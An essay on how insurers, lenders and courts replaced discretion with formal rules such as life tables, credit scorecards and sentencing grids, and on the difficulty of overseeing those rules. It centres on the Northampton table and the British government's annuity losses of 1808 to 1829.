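# What life tables, credit scores and sentencing grids show about how oversight of automated decisions weakens

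## Why institutions replace judgment with rules, and what it takes to oversee a rule

A formal rule is a written procedure that turns stated facts about a case into a decision or a number, so that two people who apply it correctly get the same answer. Where no such rule exists, someone has discretion, the power to decide a case by weighing its facts themselves. Life insurers, lenders and criminal courts once relied mainly on discretion but later replaced much of it with formal rules. Somebody then had to check the rules as well as the cases, and people who supervise automated decision systems now face the same problem.

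Insurers replaced judgment with rules before lenders and courts did. A life table gives the share of people at each age who are likely to die within a year. In 1762 the Equitable, a London society, began selling life insurance at premiums calculated from such figures. Earlier insurers had charged people of very different ages much the same price. The Equitable's directors still decided whom to accept, but the price was set by calculation. A table can be wrong for a long time before anyone acts on the error. The British government sold annuities at prices based on one English town's burial records and lost money for about two decades.

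Consumer lenders made this change in the twentieth century. American loan officers used to interview applicants, ask around, and decide. In 1956 an engineer, William Fair, and a mathematician, Earl Isaac, founded a company that sold lenders scorecards. A scorecard assigns points for each fact about an applicant, such as years in the same job, and adds them up. The lender normally accepts anyone at or above a chosen score, called the cutoff. Loan officers could still override the score, or decide a case differently from the rule, but lenders allowed them to do this less and less over the following decades.

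Until the 1970s, American judges could impose almost any prison term up to the legal maximum, and two judges could treat the same crime very differently. Minnesota in 1980 and the federal courts in 1987 adopted sentencing grids, tables that give a range of prison terms for each combination of offence seriousness and criminal record. The federal grid bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. Courts are the only one of the three institutions where decision-makers regained much of their discretion.

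### Distrust as a reason for rules

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantitative rules under pressure from outside, most of all where elites are weak, private negotiation looks suspicious and trust is low. His explanation differs from the obvious one, which is that rules work better than people. A profession with secure standing can keep using its judgment, while one that has to answer to hostile outsiders needs a procedure it can point to.

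His example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, shows the steps. According to Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the Corps worked loosely for years because the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. An act of 1936 required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before Congress could authorise a flood-control project. Opponents, including electric utilities and railroads, then sent people to the hearings, who made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but they made agency discretion very hard to defend. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival bureau counted benefits differently, got contradictory results, and argued in public for more than a decade. After that, a uniform method seemed the only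 way to avoid another such dispute.

American accountants lost their discretion in a similar way. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators disagreed, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything to it. British actuaries defended their judgment more successfully before a parliamentary committee in 1853.

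On this account, a rule often begins as a decent tool of oversight. In an interview with Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter gave the example of welfare officials who hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may well respond to the suffering of people near them, which disadvantages anyone who seems different. A rule prevents some of that. He also said in the interview that there is "power in having the authority to deviate from the rules", and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the standing to use that authority.

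An institution that adopts a rule to satisfy its critics needs the rule to look impartial, but can get by for a long time without knowing whether it is accurate. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that people may trust numbers more because experts and their clients need to than because the numbers are solid. That arrangement gives no one an incentive to validate the rule by comparing what it predicted with what later happened.

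### How well rules predict

Rules nevertheless have a good record. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book on two ways of making a forecast about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in his or her head, and statistical (or mechanical) prediction, in which an equation or a table combines them. The methods differ only in how the facts are combined, so an equation can also use an interviewer's impression if somebody records it as a rating. In all but one of the 16 to 20 studies Meehl had, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl later concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method is almost invariably equal or superior.

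A larger test, Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were close to ties. Mechanical prediction thus usually matched or beat the experts, but not always. These are averages over many fields, so they don't show whether a particular bank's scorecard is any good.

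Even when a rule only ties with human judgment, it has other advantages. It applies the same standard every day, which no group of loan officers does reliably, and it costs very little to apply once it is built. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu and Li, 2023) describes an Asian lender whose staff decided 311,200 applications by hand over 33 months. The loans averaged about $450 at roughly 18 percent a year. A six-month loan of that size earns at most about $40 in interest, which has to cover the cost of reviewing applications, including the many the lender refuses.

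### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override the equation. Suppose, he wrote, that an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the statistician's sample did not contain one. Overriding it is plainly right here, because anyone can verify the broken leg and see, without statistics, that it makes the trip unlikely.

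A case reviewer, the person who handles one case and may accept or reject the rule's answer, tends to see too many broken legs. Pollock records in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that counsellors who had the formula's answer in front of them still tended to do worse than the formula. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and that 20 of its 200 errors are true broken legs. A reviewer who overrides only those 20 raises the total to 820. If the reviewer also overrides 100 ordinary cases that merely felt unusual, this spoils about 82 right answers and corrects about 18 wrong ones. The total falls to 756, which is worse than the 800 the rule gets right with no reviewer. About 32 needless overrides would cancel the gain from the 20 good ones.

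People trust interviews partly because irrelevant information feels like knowledge. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades from their earlier grades and, for some, a free-form interview. In one condition, the person interviewed used a random system to choose answers, without the interviewer's knowledge. Interviewers were just as confident in impressions formed from random answers as in those formed from real ones, and they made better predictions for the students they had not interviewed. When asked, participants said they preferred a random interview to none.

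This suggests asking reviewers who override a rule to name the fact it could not have taken into account, then checking later whether that fact mattered. It does not show that institutions should abolish overrides.

### Who oversees what

That later check is usually somebody else's job. A rule supervisor is the person or body that checks, approves or changes the rule itself, such as an insurance regulator or a sentencing commission. This role should be distinguished from the case reviewer's, because a rule can weaken the reviewer while strengthening the supervisor. In a bank with 200 loan officers and no scorecard, each officer has great power over applicants, but the head office can barely tell what standard any of them applies. Once the bank adopts a scorecard, the officers lose most of their power, while the head office gains a single document that it can read, test and amend. Someone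 who looks only at the officers will therefore conclude that human oversight has collapsed, while someone who looks only at the head office will conclude that it is better than ever.

Whether the supervisor really gains depends on details, and four questions bring them out:

1. Who can read the rule? This covers the points or the table, the data behind it, and enough skill to follow both. A regulator who receives a table but cannot tell where it came from can read it only in a thin sense.
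2. Who can override it in a single case, on what grounds, and at what cost to themselves?
3. Who compares its results with what later happened? The institution may do this itself, or an outsider may do it as part of an audit, an inspection of the rule, its inputs or its results by someone who did not make the decisions.
4. Who can change it, and how long does a change take?

Oversight erosion happens when, over time, people lose the power to inspect, override or change a rule, use that power less, or become less able to use it well. When a legislature takes a power away, for instance by forbidding judges to sentence below a fixed term, anyone can see the loss by reading the statute. Disuse is harder to see. If a bank requires a written justification and a manager's signature for every override, and then holds the number of overrides against the officer at the end of the year, its officers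 will mostly stop overriding the rule. The manual will still allow overrides, so only a year-by-year count of them will show the change.

Bad use is harder to detect. A reviewer may override on hunches, as in the arithmetic above, or may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's or a formula's answer without enough checking. If a reviewer agrees with the rule 99 times in 100, the rule may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the files. The number of overrides is the same either way, so somebody has to know how the cases turned out to tell the difference.

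### Errors that leave no record

Often nobody can know, for half of the cases. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, call this one-sided feedback, and point to the same gap in criminal justice, where officials observe new offences only by the prisoners they released. Consider two lenders, each with 1,000 applicants, each accepting 600 of them:

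| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 570 | 570 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 30 | 30 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 360 | 100 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 40 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 70 | 330 |

Both lenders' books show only the top two rows. Each manager sees a default rate of 5 percent and has reason to be content, although B makes almost five times as many mistakes as A. The same gap in the records distorts what reviewers learn from their own overrides. An officer who lends to someone below the cutoff will find out if the borrower defaults, but one who turns away someone above it will never find out whether that person would have repaid.

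More data will not necessarily fix this. Suppose that newcomers to a city repay 90 percent of the time, and that a lender requires an expected rate of at least 88 percent. It lends to 25 newcomers, and by bad luck four default. The observed rate is 84 percent, so the lender stops lending to newcomers, collects no further evidence about them, and keeps its estimate of 84 percent indefinitely. With a true rate of 90 percent, a sample of 25 would include four or more defaults nearly one time in four. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a lender that is too generous to a group keeps lending to it and counting the defaults. Jiang and colleagues proved more generally that a model that updates only on the cases it accepted can settle below the cutoff for a kind of applicant who belongs just above it, and that the probability of this does not shrink over time. The losses from those wrong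 refusals then grow in proportion to the number of rounds of decisions.

When a lender sees repayment only on the loans it funds, the range of possible default rates across all applicants can be very wide. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. The bank funded about a third, and 2.0 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. Had it funded everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from about 0.7 percent, if every additional borrower had repaid, to about 67 percent, if every one had defaulted. The true figure is surely near the low end, but showing that requires assumptions beyond the observed outcomes.

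Those assumptions are weakest where a human reviewer made the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who may have seen things the data left out. To get a single answer about whether an algorithm would do better, the analyst has to assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that people of every kind had some chance of release. Without these assumptions, the method yields only a range. A judge who acts on a relevant fact missing from the data violates the first assumption, so the knowledge that would justify an override also makes the override hard to evaluate.

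The direct remedy is to accept some people whom the rule or the reviewer would refuse, and record what happens. This costs money, and few institutions volunteer to do it. The Asian lender did, approving every application for three weeks, 5,999 loans in all, after a period in which its staff had refused more than half. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses those outcomes to estimate how much the staff's judgment had cost the lender. It finds that evaluators favoured women through both mistaken beliefs and plain preference, and that both reduced profits. The beliefs became more accurate as evaluators watched particular borrowers repay, but the preference remained.

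Dana and colleagues describe the same kind of evidence from the University of Texas Medical School at Houston. In 1979, the state legislature forced the school to admit 50 more students from among applicants it had already rejected, largely because of their interviews. By the end of their training and first postgraduate year, these students had done as well as the others in grades, clinical work and honours, and had dropped out no more often.

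## The Northampton life table and the British government's annuity losses, 1762 to 1829

An annuity is a fixed yearly payment that lasts for as long as a named person (the nominee) lives, so the seller must track every nominee until death. This gives annuity sellers better information than lenders and medical schools, which rarely find out how the people they refused would have done. The British government had records of its nominees from 1808, but still sold annuities at the wrong price for twenty years.

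### Prices before tables

Early life insurance policies were mostly short. Lewin (2007) describes one-year contracts, usually taken out to cover a debt or a journey. The earliest known policy, from 1583, insured the life of a Londoner named William Gibbons. But an annuity might run for forty years, and its price was largely guesswork. In *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends* (1853), Francis attributed the price to "the caprice of the usurer, or the ignorance of the annuitant".

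Making better guesses required a record of the ages at which people died. In 1662 John Graunt tried to work out survival rates from London's weekly burial lists, but those lists did not give ages until 1728. The lists for Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, recorded ages earlier. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortality* (1842) recounts that the astronomer Edmond Halley used five years of them to build a life table, which the Royal Society published in 1693. The table showed how many people out of a starting group were still living at each age. Dividing the number alive at 50 by the number alive at 40 gave a 40-year-old's chance of surviving ten years, and from a series of such chances one could work out the price of an annuity.

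Bellhouse (2017) finds that for decades promoters of insurance and annuity schemes typically ignored the mathematics. James Dodson, a mathematician whom an existing society had turned away for being over 45, planned a new society that would charge by age. He died in 1757, before it opened as the Equitable in September 1762. According to Bellhouse, the Equitable did not change the industry much. The turning point was a crisis in 1770, when the philosopher and mathematician Richard Price and others showed that a dozen or more new annuity societies had promised more than they could ever pay. Outsiders could now use a life table to detect an insolvency that a society's own managers didn't know about.

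### From a table to a price

Suppose 100 people aged 90 each want an annuity that pays £10 at the end of every year they survive. The seller's life table shows too many early deaths.

| | Forecast from the table | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after one year | 60 | 75 |
| Alive after two years | 30 | 50 |
| Alive after three years | 10 | 25 |
| Alive after four years | 0 | 0 |
| Number of £10 payments | 100 | 150 |
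| Cost of each annuity | £10 | £15 |

The seller charges £10 a head, collects £1,000, and ends up paying out £1,500.

Suppose the same 100 people instead buy one-year life insurance that pays £100 to the family of anyone who dies. The table forecasts 40 deaths, so the insurer charges £40 each and collects £4,000. Only 25 people die, so the insurer pays out £2,500 and keeps £1,500. The insurer profits from the same error that caused the annuity seller's loss.

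A real price also allows for interest, because the seller can earn interest on the buyer's money before paying it out. At 5 percent, £1 due in three years is worth about £0.86 now (Encyclopaedia Britannica, *Annuities*, 1860). At that rate, the annuity in the example should cost £13.84, but the seller charges £9.30, which is still about a third too low.

The insurer can also discover its error sooner than the annuity seller can. After one year the insurer has settled every claim and can count its gain. The annuity seller has paid out £750 of the £1,000 and still has £250. To notice the error, it would have to compare that with the £400 it expected to have left. Its money runs out in the second year, but this could take decades if the nominees were 50 or 60 rather than 90.

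### How Price built the Northampton table

The table that caused the losses appeared in Price's *Observations on Reversionary Payments* of 1771, and he revised it in the fourth edition. All Saints, the largest parish in Northampton, had recorded ages at death since 1735. Price's account of the data, reprinted in *On Probability*, gives 4,689 burials over 46 years, including 1,529 of children under two, compared with about 4,200 christenings. Price scaled these figures to an imaginary generation of 11,650 births. He didn't explain why he chose that number or how he filled in the ages between the ten-year groups. In the finished table, 4,385 people reach the age of 30 and 3,635 reach 40, so about one in six 30-year-olds dies within ten years.

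A table built from burials treats the deaths of many generations as if they were the deaths of one. This works if a town has the same number of births every year and nobody moves in or out. In a growing town, the old people who die in a given year come from smaller generations than the infants who die that year. The burial list therefore has too few old people, and the table understates how long people live.

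Price had reason to think Northampton was not growing, since burials exceeded christenings. But he counted christenings as births, and the town had many Baptists, who do not christen infants. About 2,280 of the dead were under 20. If there were 4,200 births, 46 percent of the children survived to 20. If there were as many births as burials, 51 percent did, and any births beyond that would raise the figure further. Leaving out the unregistered births made childhood look deadlier than it was and hid the growth that would have given Price reason to doubt his adult figures.

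Price then adjusted the data to look more like other registers. More people had died in their twenties than in their thirties, which no other town's register showed. He put this down to a local accident and spread the deaths evenly between 22 and 40. For infants he borrowed proportions from Chester. He listed these changes in a note to the fourth edition, so a careful reader could have challenged any of them. In 1849 the Registrar-General, whose office recorded births and deaths in England, published "true" and "false" Northampton tables with the premiums calculated from each.

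### The insurer's surplus

The Equitable based its premiums on the Northampton table. Its actuary, Price's nephew William Morgan, compared the table with actual deaths. In 1800 he told the society's members that over the previous thirty years deaths among people in their forties had been about three-fifths of the number in the table. This was a proper validation, but he disclosed very little of it. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Annuities* (1842) complains that he gave the result for each ten-year age group as a ratio of two single digits, and for the next 25 years said only that the proportions had not changed.

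In 1828 he finally published counts for the preceding twelve years, which showed 1,489 deaths among insured people over 20. By Britannica's calculation, the Northampton table would have predicted 3,135. Among people in their thirties, there were 106 deaths, and the table would have predicted 299.

Britannica doubted that the society's care in choosing whom to insure explained the gap, because people in poor health were always applying and an insurer needed all its caution just to keep its members as healthy as the general public. On that view, most of the gap came from the table.

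Even Morgan misdescribed his own records. He once said the society's deaths over twenty years came from a population of more than 150,000. He had added together the number of policies in force each year, and many people had several policies. The later edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica put the average number of people insured at just under 6,000.

None of this hurt the Equitable. Premiums that were too high produced a surplus, which the members divided among themselves, and a manager could reasonably call that prudence. Some people must have decided that the insurance cost too much and gone without, but the society's books did not record them, another case of one-sided feedback. Pressure for better figures came when competing insurers set off arguments about rates, and when members wanted to know how much profit there was to share in 1829. In 1834 the society printed the histories of all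 21,398 people it had insured up to the end of 1828. A later actuarial paper, *On the Method used by Dr. Price*, describes the Northampton table as still in considerable use.

### The Act of 1808

Britain's government debt in 1808 consisted almost entirely of Consols, bonds that paid interest for ever. The Life Annuity Act let holders exchange them for an annuity that paid until a named person, the nominee, died. Rothschild (2007) reports in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets* that the government meant to charge a fair price plus 2 percent. It calculated the price from the market value of Consols and the nominee's age, using the Northampton table. Francis gives the government a kinder motive, which was to offer families somewhere safe to put their money because private annuity sellers kept failing.

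Parliament wrote the tables into the Act. The government had no actuary of its own, so the Treasury consulted Morgan, who advised it to use the Northampton figures. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, records that he prepared annuity tables for the National Debt Office that year. It is unclear why he recommended the figures, since he had told the Equitable's members eight years earlier that people were outliving the table. Francis thought the government was scarcely to blame for choosing the table that most insurers used. But insurers used it because it predicted too many deaths, which made it safe for them. Monck, a member of Parliament, said in an 1828 debate recorded in Hansard that "whatever was gain to the Insurance office was loss to the country".

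Two other features of the annuities added to the losses. Men and women of the same age paid the same price, although women lived longer. The buyer also did not have to be the nominee, so an investor could choose someone in excellent health, buy an annuity on that person's life, and collect until the person died. Francis reports that insurance offices made good profits by buying these annuities and reselling them. The commissioners of Greenwich Hospital, a home for old sailors, chose their healthiest pensioners and bought large annuities on their lives.

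The insurers therefore had two reasons to keep quiet, since they gained from the table both when they sold insurance and when they bought annuities. Odlyzko (2025) writes in *J. M. W. Turner, a celebrated painter and unrecognized financial arbitrageur* that it was common knowledge in the trade that premiums based on the table were very profitable, but ministers apparently did not know it.

Officials could not easily see these losses. Each sale immediately removed some Consols from the national debt, which was the purpose of the Act, but the losses came later, in payments to people who lived longer than the table predicted. By January 1826 the government had sold 6,892 annuities, and 5,344 of the nominees were still alive. An official who did not know how many survivors to expect could learn little from that second number. The government could have detected the problem in any year, because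 the registers it kept for making payments recorded each nominee's age and date of death. For the first decade, nobody had the job of comparing those records with the table.

### Nine years of warnings

In May 1819 Moses Wing, a Londoner, wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer that the tables were unsuitable for annuities and were costing the public a great deal. The Chancellor replied that he did not think a change expedient and that new tables would be very difficult to compute. Wing wrote again with figures worked out from tables that another author had calculated long before the Act. He put the loss at 8 percent on some annuities and as much as 24 percent on others, and at £2,691,200 on £12 million of Consols at some rates. When he raised the matter again in 1825, the Chancellor thanked him, admitted that the government knew the tables were inaccurate, and said that inquiries were under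 way. This account comes from Hansard's summary of a petition that Alderman Waithman presented for Wing in April 1828.

John Finlaison, then an official at the Admiralty, also raised the alarm in 1819. Accounts differ on what followed. In one, the Chancellor, Nicholas Vansittart, immediately set him to work on the death records of government annuitants, and Finlaison finished in 1822. Rothschild writes that the government took no active steps until 1823, when Parliament commissioned the study. Waithman told the Commons in 1828 that Finlaison had been drawing £500 a year to produce tables promised eight years before. The earlier date fits better with the tables the government eventually adopted, because they use records of its own annuitants that stop at 1822. Parliament may well have formally commissioned work that had already begun. Either way, the government kept selling annuities at the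 old prices for years after officials knew the prices were wrong.

By 1828 there were rumours that the government was losing £100,000 a week. The Chancellor replied that it had granted only £640,000 in life annuities altogether. Lord Althorp, defending Finlaison in the Commons that March, said the actual estimate was about £95,000 a year, or £8,000 a month.

Finlaison had also compared the annuities with leaving the same money in the Sinking Fund, a government fund that bought back debt. He looked sixty years ahead, to when he expected the last nominee to die. According to Hansard, he concluded that the country would by then have paid off £32,000,000 less debt than it would have without the annuities. Francis gives £3,200,000. Hansard's figure is more plausible because, at the 4.5 percent interest Finlaison assumed, it is equivalent to about £2.3 million in 1828, which is close to Wing's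 figure. Francis's is equivalent to about £230,000, hardly more than two years of the losses Althorp described.

In the Commons, Hudson Gurney objected that people who calculated such tables always assumed something that never happened. J. C. Herries pointed out that the death rate had fallen in forty years from one person in 40 to one in 56, so part of the error came from falling mortality. Joseph Hume credited vaccination for the fall, warned that epidemics might return, and asked ministers to review any new tables before long. Herries and Hume had identified a second problem, which was that even a table that was right in 1780 would have been wrong by 1828. The Act fixed the prices without any arrangement for checking them.

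Parliament repealed the Act that spring and sales stopped. Finlaison's 1829 report drew on the histories of 22,352 nominees, 10,077 of whom had died. The histories went back to a scheme of 1693, and the report gave separate tables for men and women. Sales resumed in November 1829 at prices based on his work.

### Bad table or healthy buyers?

The Northampton table overstated deaths in the general population, and annuity buyers were probably healthier than average. Rothschild tried to measure the second effect, which economists call adverse selection. When everyone of the same age pays the same price, the people who expect to live longest are the most eager to buy.

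The surviving records give only totals at each age, so nobody can follow individual nominees from purchase to death. To estimate the expected average age at death, Rothschild started from the nominees' ages at purchase and simulated their deaths 4,000 times at the Northampton rates. Rothschild then put in the actual deaths up to 1826 and simulated only the rest. The average rose from 72.3 to 73.0 years for men and from 71.3 to 72.8 for women. Chance could not plausibly explain either increase. Both are probably underestimates, because the calculation assumes that the survivors died at the Northampton rates after 1826.

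These gaps are not as strong evidence of selection as Rothschild claims. The test assumes that the Northampton table accurately represented the population's mortality, but it did not, and Price's errors caused some of the gap.

A second test avoids this difficulty. Finlaison had built his tables from annuitants, so they already allowed for the good health of the usual buyer. Rothschild compared the tables' predictions with how long nominees up to 1850 lived, leaving out those the government had identified as speculators' choices. The men lived about a year longer than predicted and the women about four months longer. General improvements in health might explain some of that, but they could hardly explain the results among the nominees speculators had chosen, where one group of 353 men, aged 59 to 64 when nominated, lived almost three years longer than the tables predicted.

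Buyers also responded quickly to the new prices. Men made up 30 percent of nominees under the old single price, and about 41 percent of new nominees once women's annuities cost more.

### The corrected table and the old men of Cumberland

Before the new prices took effect, someone showed the tables to a gentleman at the Bank of England, who said at once that annuities on very old people were too cheap. When officials told him that the figures represented the average length of life, he replied, according to Francis, "if select lives are brought, what becomes of your average?"

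Under the new tables, £100 bought an annuity of £62 a year on the life of a man of 90. Payments were half-yearly, with the first due within about three months, so the buyer recovered the whole price if the man lived another fifteen months. Agents searched Scotland, Cumberland and Westmorland for robust men of that age and had doctors examine them. Francis tells of a landowner who paid a doctor 25 guineas a year for as long as one old man stayed alive, and of a clergyman who had funds to support three elderly fishermen through the winter. One stockbroker looked for candidates among the Greenwich pensioners, who all said they were 90 or more, but parish registers showed that some had added ten or twenty years to their ages.

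Death records support Francis's main point, though he may have embellished the details. Rothschild found that 288 men whom speculators nominated at ages 73 to 84 lived on average 25 percent longer after nomination than Finlaison's tables predicted. The 34 men nominated at 85 to 92 lived on average 94 percent longer than predicted.

Finlaison had made a different mistake from Price's. The old scheme had capped payments at the age of 75, so almost nobody had bought an annuity on an older person. His death rates for the very old came from people who had become nominees when they were much younger and had since grown old and frail. The rates were accurate for those people but not for men of 90 whom an agent had just picked because they could still walk eight miles. Checking the rates against past annuitants would not have revealed this, because there had been hardly any such nominees under the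 old rules.

The government reacted much faster this time. A clause in the new Act allowed ministers to stop granting annuities on terms that might prove unfavourable, and Henry Goulburn, the Chancellor, used it without having to wait for Parliament to repeal anything. According to Odlyzko, investors, increasingly insurance companies, kept finding ways to profit even as the government tightened the rules from time to time.

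## Who checked the insurers' tables, 1844 to the present

Goulburn could stop selling mispriced annuities because the government was the seller. No minister had that power over private insurers, and the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made them easier to start. Promoters could form a company by registering it and publishing some accounts, with no minimum capital. The Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004) counts 47 companies that provisionally registered to sell life insurance in 1845, all of which had gone by 1887.

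Customers had more to lose than they did with one-year policies. Many now bought insurance for life at a level premium. Because the risk of death rises with age, a level premium is more than the insurer needs in the early years and less than it needs later, so the insurer has to save the early surplus. Hendriks pointed out in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance* that a company could owe this duty to a young customer for eighty years. Like an annuity seller, a life insurer could now go on paying every claim for decades after becoming insolvent.

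### The committee of 1853

In 1853 James Wilson, a member of Parliament, obtained a Select Committee on Assurance Associations after telling the Commons alarming stories about the new companies. The committee found less fraud than he had expected. According to The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance*, promoters had proposed 311 companies under the 1844 Act, 140 had completed registration, and 96 were still trading. The magazine took comfort that no company had yet failed to pay a lawful policy, but none of these companies was ten years old, and most of their customers were still alive.

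The 1853 committee wanted a test of soundness that an official could apply from outside, but experienced actuaries from reputable companies said there wasn't one. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of their evidence, in which they argued that a sound company depended on judgment and that uniform state rules might produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell had told an earlier committee that a government actuary would probably be a brilliant mathematician fresh from university who knew nothing about setting premiums. When the 1853 committee asked how it could rely on a company's financial reports, Samuel Ingall replied that "the best security is the character of the parties giving them". William Farr, the statistician in the Registrar-General's office, assured the members that actuaries were gentlemen.

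The warning about uniform errors was sound. Parliament had put a single table into law in 1808, and every annuity sold under the Act had the wrong price. If each company chooses its own table, one mistake is less likely to ruin them all. The argument from character was weaker, because customers could not tell an honest actuary from one who only seemed honest. It also suited the established companies, whose reputations were their main advantage over new ones.

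The committee recommended a separate law for insurers and a minimum capital of £10,000, paid up and invested in government bonds. The Institute of Actuaries' journal, in *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, welcomed the recommendations as close to the Institute's own resolutions. Hendriks, actuary to an older company, thought the sum far too small. A company with £10,000 could insure lives for £100,000 or for £10 million, and the bonds might lose 40 percent of their value in a war. He suggested that the required capital grow with the amount insured.

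### Freedom with publicity

Parliament passed a separate law only in 1870, after the Albert, a company that had absorbed many smaller ones, collapsed and left its policyholders unpaid. The Life Assurance Companies Act required new companies to deposit £20,000, and all companies to publish their accounts and have an actuary investigate their finances at intervals. Each company then sent the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a summary stating which life table and interest rate the actuary had used. The company still chose both. People later called this arrangement "freedom with publicity".

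Two of the Board's officials, Malcolm and Hamilton, reported on the results in 1874. The Spectator printed long extracts, including their complaint that some companies had counted future expenses, and even agents' future commissions, as present profit. To see how this worked, suppose 100 people buy two-year policies that pay £100 at death, and the table correctly forecasts 10 deaths in the first year and 20 in the second. Leaving interest aside, a yearly premium of £15.79 would cover the claims exactly. The company charges £20 because it also spends £4 a year on each policy. After one year it has collected £2,000, spent £400 and paid £1,000 in claims, so it holds £600. It must then decide how much of this it can hand out as profit.

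| | Manager counts the full £20 of each future premium | Manager counts only £15.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the manager thinks necessary | £200 | £579 |
| Paid out as profit | £400 | £21 |
| Second-year premiums after expenses | £1,440 | £1,440 |
| Available for second-year claims | £1,640 | £2,019 |
| Second-year claims | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Both managers use the same correct table, but one of them bankrupts the company. The officials also estimated that a wrong life table would typically leave a company's reserve about one-tenth too small, while too optimistic an interest rate would leave it about one-thirteenth too small and counting too much of the premium would leave it a quarter too small. A committee that had fixed the table in 1853 would therefore have dealt with one of the smaller dangers.

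The Board rejected the worst returns and asked for new ones. It accepted others with hesitation, and it apparently had no power to act against a company that had merely spent some of its future profits in advance. The remaining check was publicity. The Spectator thought any intelligent person could now choose a company by reading the officials' appendix, which showed how much of its premiums each company spent. Rawlings (2018), in *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, connects the Act with fierce divisions inside the industry and notes that only six new life offices opened in its first thirteen years. The deposit may have protected established insurers as well as their customers.

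### Commissioners who did the sums themselves

Massachusetts had taken a different course in 1858, largely because of Elizur Wright, a former mathematics professor and anti-slavery campaigner. On a visit to London he had watched speculators bid at auction for the life policies of old men who could no longer pay the premiums. As insurance commissioner he calculated for himself what each company owed on its policies, using a table drawn from the experience of seventeen English life offices and interest at 4 percent. His method, called net valuation, counted only the part of each future premium needed for claims according to the table, as the second manager in the example did. A company that held less than the result was officially unsound, even if its own actuary disagreed.

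The official table fixed the reserve a company had to hold, but the company could still set its own prices. This gave Wright the standard test that the British actuaries had called impossible. He gave up some accuracy, since no company's customers die exactly as the table predicts, but companies could no longer improve their position by choosing convenient assumptions.

Each state supervised insurance separately, so a company selling policies in many states faced many commissioners. In May 1871 George Miller, New York's superintendent of insurance, brought together officials from about twenty states. The official report of the National Insurance Convention blamed retaliatory state laws and "irregular, capricious official regulations" for holding the business back. The president of a large marine insurer wrote to ask that each company answer only to its home state's superintendent. The commissioners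 kept meeting, and their organisation is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

The American Experience table, which an actuary built in the 1860s from the records of one New York company, remained the usual basis for reserves until the 1940s, although mortality had fallen greatly by then. Because overstating mortality made insurers safer, officials who worried mainly about insolvency had little reason to replace the table quickly.

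### Adding up an applicant

Neither system gave insurers a rule for applicants with a heart murmur. Company doctors decided such cases, usually by accepting or refusing the applicant. Brown (1989), in *The Association of Life Insurance Medical Directors of America*, describes how Oscar Rogers, a doctor at New York Life, began in 1890 to study how the company's earlier customers had fared. By 1896 he could estimate the risk for many people with impairments, and the company cautiously began to insure them at higher prices. Rogers and the actuary Arthur Hunter presented the full method to a joint meeting of doctors and actuaries in October 1919, a date recorded in the reinsurer Hannover Re's *Credit Programs* (2016).

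The method gives the average accepted applicant a value of 100. Each unfavourable fact adds points, called debits, and each favourable fact subtracts points, called credits. The total is the applicant's expected death rate as a percentage of the average.

*The Statistical Basis of the Numerical Rating System* describes manuals in which the lowest rating for build is 95 and minor problems add as few as 10 points each. An invented applicant, a heavily built man of 45, might be rated 120 for his height and weight. He gets 10 more points for each of three minor problems: pleurisy long ago, slightly high blood pressure and a family that is not long-lived. His total is 150, so if 4 in 1,000 average customers of his age die in a year, the company expects 6 in 1,000 people like him to die. The two additional deaths cost about $2 a year for every $1,000 of insurance. On the scale in Fulks (2023),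 *Debits, Credits and Flats*, his 50 debits (the points above 100) would place him in the class that American insurers call Table 2 or Table B.

The medical director could still change the total. Heavy people often have high blood pressure, so the death rates behind the figure of 120 already include some deaths from high blood pressure. Adding another 10 points for it may count the same danger twice. In other cases, two conditions together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Rogers and Hunter told users to adjust for such links where the evidence was clear, but the doctor had to decide when it was clear enough. Webster (1959), in *Selection of Risks*, adds that underwriters, the staff who assess applicants, did not let several small credits cancel one serious debit.

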